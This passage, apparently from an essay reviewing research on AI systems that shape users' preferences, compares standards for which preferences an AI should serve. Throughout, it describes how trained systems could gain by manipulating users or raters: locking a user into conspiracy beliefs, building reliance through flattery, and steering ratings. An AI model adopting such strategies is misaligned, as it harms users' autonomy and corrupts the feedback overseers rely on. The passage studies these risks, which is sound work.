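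The comparison relies on strong assumptions: what the system observes must be enough to identify a person's cognitive state, people in the same state must change in the same ways, and training must cover enough different starting points. For chatbots, Carroll and colleagues also treat each fragment of text as a step and assume that raters return to the same state before reading each response. They concede that this stretches the idea of preference change. If each step is instead a whole response, the same training looks like an objective with a horizon of one. Raters are often not the people who later use the chatbot, and then the direct incentive is to influence the raters.

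Carroll and colleagues say that most recommender systems in use optimise only for the next step. But a system that picks each video separately can still aim at a long-term measure, such as the length of the user's whole session. If its developers repeatedly retrain it on the results, it can in theory arrive at the same strategy as a system that plans ahead. Carroll and colleagues have a good argument that training could favour influencing users, but whether real systems have found such strategies is an empirical question.

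### Evidence of influence

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) reports a randomised controlled trial in which 233 participants faced hypothetical financial and emotional decisions. Some dealt with a neutral AI agent and others with manipulative ones. Participants in the manipulative groups were significantly more likely to shift their preferences towards harmful options and away from the best ones.

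The agents were designed to manipulate, so the trial does not show whether ordinary training produces manipulation. It also measured preferences among options in invented situations. A person might choose the worse product after a persuasive conversation without any lasting change in her values.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ordinary use instead. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, the lead authors' employer. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, or that the user was letting the AI make moral judgments or decisions that depend on personal values. The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared at that level in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

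These figures mainly measure potential, because a transcript rarely shows whether someone's beliefs or values changed. In a few exceptions, users adopted conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed and acted on them in the real world. Others sent personal messages that the AI had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The first group is evidence of changed beliefs and the second of changed actions, but neither establishes a lasting change in preferences, and the regret suggests that those users still had their old standards. Someone whose preferences had changed completely might have nothing to regret, so researchers who look for regret could miss the most thorough cases of influence.

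Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline, which is a concern if developers train on such ratings. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a model trained to predict which responses people prefer, and to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones, sometimes gave the more disempowering response a higher score. Sharma and colleagues allow that people may simply like to defer. The ratings are consistent with both that explanation and the possibility that the AI had influenced the users' judgment.

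### Choices as evidence of preferences

If an AI influences people's choices, those choices become a worse guide to what it should do for them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) criticise the standard justification for recommender systems, that they estimate users' preferences and recommend items that satisfy them. They argue that researchers lack a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, so it is doubtful whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

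They list self-fulfilling prediction among their themes. In the example of the man and the watches, the service might predict that he will like watch clips, show him little else and then record his clicks as successes. Its predictions would look equally accurate whether he already liked watch clips or came to like them because of the service.

An AI can also influence people's choices without changing their preferences. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an AI's advice in some fraction of her decisions. Each message can raise this fraction by closing part of the gap between it and 100 percent, and the fraction falls with disuse. For example, if she follows the advice 20 percent of the time and a flattering message closes a tenth of the gap, she will then follow it 28 percent of the time, before any decline from disuse.

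As in Bob's case, the benefit of influence comes later, so influence is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's example, an AI rewarded for approval in each round does best by never building up reliance if a session has fifteen rounds, but by building it up if a session has sixteen. Oberman deliberately leaves changes in what the person wants out of the model. Oberman describes a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and who a year later still wants to reach the same places but cannot reconstruct the route alone.

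This driver has no AI-shaped preference, but value learning could still go wrong. If she takes the coast road only because the assistant told her to, an AI that learns from her choices may mistake that advice for her preference and infer that she likes the coast.

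## Rival answers on which preferences an AI should serve

Something has shaped every preference a person has, so outside influence alone is a weak reason for developers to ignore all AI-shaped preferences, even if that would be the simplest approach. A man who got his taste for watches from a video feed could have got it from his brother-in-law, and nobody would then tell a jeweller to disregard it. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, warn against imagining a self that is closed to outside influence, because psychologists have found that surroundings and automatic reactions can drive even choices that seem to define who someone is. They add that theories of autonomy that look at a person's history struggle to distinguish, without being arbitrary, causes that undermine autonomy from ordinary ones.

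This objection defeats a blanket exclusion of AI-shaped preferences, but it doesn't show that all influences are equally good. Unlike a brother-in-law who gets someone interested in watches, an AI system can try thousands of approaches and keep whichever makes watches hardest to resist. Anyone who wants to exclude a preference has to say what was wrong with the particular influence, or with what it made the person want.

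### Influence that people want

Sometimes users want an AI to influence them. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main value may lie in changing people. Suppose a chatbot helps a man overcome his fear of flying, and he now wants to visit Japan. A travel assistant that ignored this wish because an AI helped shape it would work against the purpose of the therapy.

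Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommender systems can both help and hinder people in being authentic, which he says involves understanding which desires they endorse on reflection and acting on those desires. Recommenders hinder people from acting on the desires they endorse because the systems learn mostly from behaviour. If someone stays on a video for twelve seconds, the system can't determine whether they enjoyed it, hated it or stopped to talk to someone. Brown also cites an experiment in which 78 percent of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept using them into the final weeks without being paid to, which suggests that many had been using their phones more than they wanted to.

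Recommendations can also help people understand themselves. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian or bisexual characters. He also imagines Hao, a married man who has long known that he is bisexual but has treated it as unimportant. Hao's feed fills with LGBTQ+ content, he concludes that he behaves like other members of that community, and he comes to want to explore this side of himself. He may be wrong about why he sees the content, since the system could be basing its recommendations on his neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants users to be able to see why content is recommended and to control the recommendations. AI shaped Hao's new desire, but if he still has it after learning that the recommendations were based on his neighbourhood, there seems little reason to disregard it.

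### The preferences people start with

A developer might instead have the AI serve the preferences a person had at the start. The AI would get no reward for satisfying later preferences, so it seems to have no incentive to change them. This standard protects Bob, who would become a conspiracy theorist if the AI showed him conspiracy content. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, its best strategy is to keep him one, and to make him one again if he ever recovers by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the AI may not help, because whenever developers ask Bob what he wants, he will ask for more conspiracy content.

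Serving initial preferences can also give an AI a reason to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man named Derek who wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he will dislike it and rate each step of that life at −10. Suppose that beforehand he rates each step as a poet at +10 and each step of his present life at 0 (both numbers are invented). Ten steps as a poet then earn the AI 100 points by his initial preferences, but he would rate them at −100 while living them. The AI still scores highest by keeping him a poet, even though it has turned him into someone who no longer shares the preferences it is serving.

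Serving Derek's final preferences works no better here. Under that objective, the AI's best strategy is to encourage him until the last step and then stop, apparently because he would then become ambitious again and approve of a life he did not enjoy.

The example shows that an AI can change people's preferences even if it serves only the ones they started with. One could still defend the assistant, since Derek wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, and his misery doesn't prove that the poems weren't worth it.

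### What people would have wanted anyway

Under a baseline standard, the AI serves the preferences the person would have had at each step if the AI had done nothing. This avoids the lock-in, because Bob recovers when the AI does nothing, and the AI then serves the recovered Bob. But the standard gives the AI no credit for helping people reach better preferences than they would have reached alone. It also fails in Derek's case, because he would have stayed ambitious without the AI, so the AI again pushes him into poetry. Developers could instead let the AI serve people's current preferences but forbid it from causing any departure from the baseline. But in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the AI then does nothing.

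What would have happened without the AI's intervention may also be bad. Jayamma, the brick worker who did not protest about her pay, would have gone on expecting little. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. It is also not always clear what counts as doing nothing, since a news feed has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

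Developers would also have to predict how people's preferences would change without the AI's influence, and those preferences are unstable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. No AI was trying to change their minds, but if one had been advising them, a developer comparing their answers before and after could easily have mistaken this instability for the AI's influence.

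Some of the changes were probably noise. But Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, which suggests some real drift. Many participants came to rely more on the factor they cared about most. They may have been working out what they thought or getting tired, and Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone cannot reveal which. We can't infer from a two-week study of imaginary patients how far preferences drift over years. Still, these changes are a problem for initial preferences as well as for the baseline, because a developer who asks only once may record a temporary view.

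### The preferences people ought to have

An AI could instead serve the preferences a person would have under ideal conditions, such as full information and calm reflection. Baber's defence of preference satisfaction relied on such a standard. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one for AI, based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. An AI using this kind of standard could discount Bob's conspiracy theories and Jayamma's resignation.

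However, someone has to decide which conditions are ideal. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that preferences don't determine what counts as full information, so any method of correcting them depends on judgments from elsewhere. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that the demand for calm reflection is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. Choosing an ideal version of someone also doesn't stop the AI from changing that version. Even if the ambitious Derek is the ideal one, the AI will still turn him into the unhappy poet.

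### No version worse off

Carroll and colleagues propose a standard that avoids choosing between versions of a person. The AI may follow a strategy, including one that influences the person, only if every version of the person that it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. If several strategies qualify, the AI picks one for which no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another.

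Often no such way exists. The original Bob rates even one exposure to conspiracy content below inaction, which rules it out, and Diana's ratings when she is tired rule out the personal trainer's nudge. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if an AI has no unambiguously good actions available, developers should reconsider whether to build it.

The standard also lets preferences that an AI has not created, and may never create, limit what it may do for someone now. Suppose the AI could show Bob an excellent course on judging evidence. The conspiracy theorist he could become might hate the course enough to rate it below inaction. The standard would then rule out the course, even if Bob had never seen a conspiracy video.

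The table compares the best strategies under these standards, for a Bob who starts with his original preferences.

| Standard | Bob | Derek | Diana, when tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Leave him alone | Push him to write | Leave her alone |
| Inaction baseline | Leave him alone | Push him to write | Leave her alone |
| Ideal preferences | Depends which Bob is ideal | Depends which Derek is ideal | Depends which Diana is ideal |
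| No version worse off | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

### Why the numbers cannot decide

Because Bob and Diana have the same ratings, no rule based only on the numbers can protect Bob and still nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a right answer, the mathematics of the case may not be enough to determine it.

They also prove that developers who have chosen a standard can rewrite the problem as one with a fixed reward function. In the rewritten problem, the AI keeps a record of everything that has happened and receives its whole score at the end. An AI can therefore pursue any of these standards by ordinary methods, but the proof doesn't help developers choose one.

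One could object that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as that conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise is usually healthy. If the ratings reflected these facts, the two cases would no longer match. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on missing information, but doubt that developers could ever collect everything relevant. They are probably right, but developers could still collect some of it by asking how a preference formed, what it is a preference for, and whether the person wanted to acquire it. The last question matters for Diana too, because nudging her while she objects may be paternalistic.

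### Asking people how they want to change

Franklin and colleagues argue that any ethics of preference change must consider both meta-preferences, which are preferences about what preferences to have, and preferences about how to acquire them. A smoker may want to lose his craving for cigarettes but not want to be hypnotised. On a good day, Diana could tell her trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. If Bob has made no such request about conspiracy videos, the AI can treat Diana and Bob differently even though their ratings are identical. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

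An AI can shape meta-preferences too. Suppose a woman watches three hours of clips a night and wishes she watched less. If her feed also shows her people mocking self-control, she may lose that wish and keep the habit. Friedman's obedient wife was in a similar position, because her upbringing had shaped the standards by which she judged her own desires. A developer could rely on the meta-preferences the woman had before she used the feed, but that could hold her to old standards, which people sometimes have good reason to relax. If the developer relies on her latest ones, the AI can gain by changing them. The developer therefore faces the same choice between initial, current and ideal preferences when deciding which meta-preferences to count.

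Diana's request is more trustworthy than most meta-preferences because it was specifically about the nudge and she made it beforehand. Developers therefore have a reason to ask people about specific influences in advance, though this won't help with influences that nobody foresaw.

### The standards of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI should meet the standards of its social role, such as that of an assistant, rather than aim to satisfy preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. An AI tutor, for instance, might have to teach accurately, welcome disagreement and avoid making students dependent on it. It could follow these rules without working out whether a student's old or new preferences should count, and persuading one student to want something else wouldn't change the rules.

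Holding an AI to the norms of its role makes manipulation harder, but an AI with millions of users could gradually change what people expect of a role such as tutor. Existing norms can also be unjust, such as those requiring wives to obey their husbands, and people who have grown up with low expectations may negotiate for too little. A company might also call its product an entertainer to escape the standards of a tutor. Still, people can debate a role in public before an AI fills it, which they can't do with each future user's private preferences.

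### Limits on change

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will change people's preferences and propose rules for how it does so. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits. It should not create lasting conflict between the person's immediate wants and deeper values, or leave her regretting what happened. It should not move her preferences too far or too fast from a baseline, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

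The first two limits are vulnerable to the same problem as meta-preferences. Kanwal and Tran measure regret by the preferences the person has at the end, which the AI may have shaped. A feed could also remove the conflict between a user's cravings and her ambitions by weakening her ambitions.

The limit on movement is more robust because it doesn't depend on her approval. If the AI can change her preferences only slightly, it can distort her final judgment only slightly. But good teaching may change people a great deal. Kanwal and Tran therefore allow the baseline to vary, so that developers might compare an AI tutor with a human one. Someone still has to choose the baseline and the size of the limit. Their formula also misses some kinds of influence because it compares average preferences. A feed that was equally likely to drive a moderate voter to the far left or the far right could leave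 the average unchanged, and the formula would then show no influence.

The rule about factual beliefs would protect Bob but not the man who likes watches, since he may believe nothing false. Kanwal and Tran offer their scheme as a starting point and leave most of the measurements open, so no one has tested whether the limits would work together in a real system.

### A tutor and a feed

In one hypothetical case, an AI tutor tells a student it hopes to get her to enjoy jazz. It plays her records and explains what to listen for, and after a few months she loves jazz. In another, a feed learns to show a man short clips whenever he is lonely, and he develops a craving for them that he cannot explain.

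Under Colburn's test, an influence is covert if it would stop explaining the preference once the person knew about it. The student's preference passes because she knew about the lessons all along. The man's case depends on what happens when someone shows him how the feed timed the clips. If his craving disappears, the influence was covert. But the craving may well survive, as a smoker's does after a lecture on nicotine, and then it passes the test. Franklin and colleagues read Colburn as ruling out induced addiction because the person was unaware of the process. That reading is too broad, since Colburn did not think being unaware of a cause was enough to make it covert.

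Under a content test, an AI should instead serve a preference if what the person wants is good for them, however they came to want it. The man's preference for the clips fails if watching them makes him lose sleep and friends. The student's preference for jazz passes on any ordinary view of what is good for people. But Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to distinguish values such as love and responsibility from addictions, fads and tastes, and a liking for jazz may be only a taste. Their distinction could help an AI decide what matters most in the student's life, though the AI should still play her jazz if she asks for music.

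The tests disagree more clearly when the details change.

| Case | Covert-influence test | Content test |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor openly cultivates a taste for jazz | Passes | Passes |
| Feed builds a harmful craving that fades once explained | Fails | Fails |
| Feed builds a harmful craving that survives explanation | Passes | Fails |
| Feed secretly builds a taste for jazz that fades once explained | Fails | Passes |
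| Tutor openly cultivates a love of reckless gambling | Passes | Fails |

A man may still crave a feed's harmful clips after learning how the feed created the craving. If he wishes he didn't have it, a developer can appeal to that wish. If the feed has removed the wish as well, the developer has to argue that the clips are bad for him whatever he thinks, and answer the charge of paternalism. A taste for jazz that an AI secretly instilled is easier to deal with, because the developer can tell the listener where it came from. The AI can then keep playing jazz if he still wants it, or play something else.
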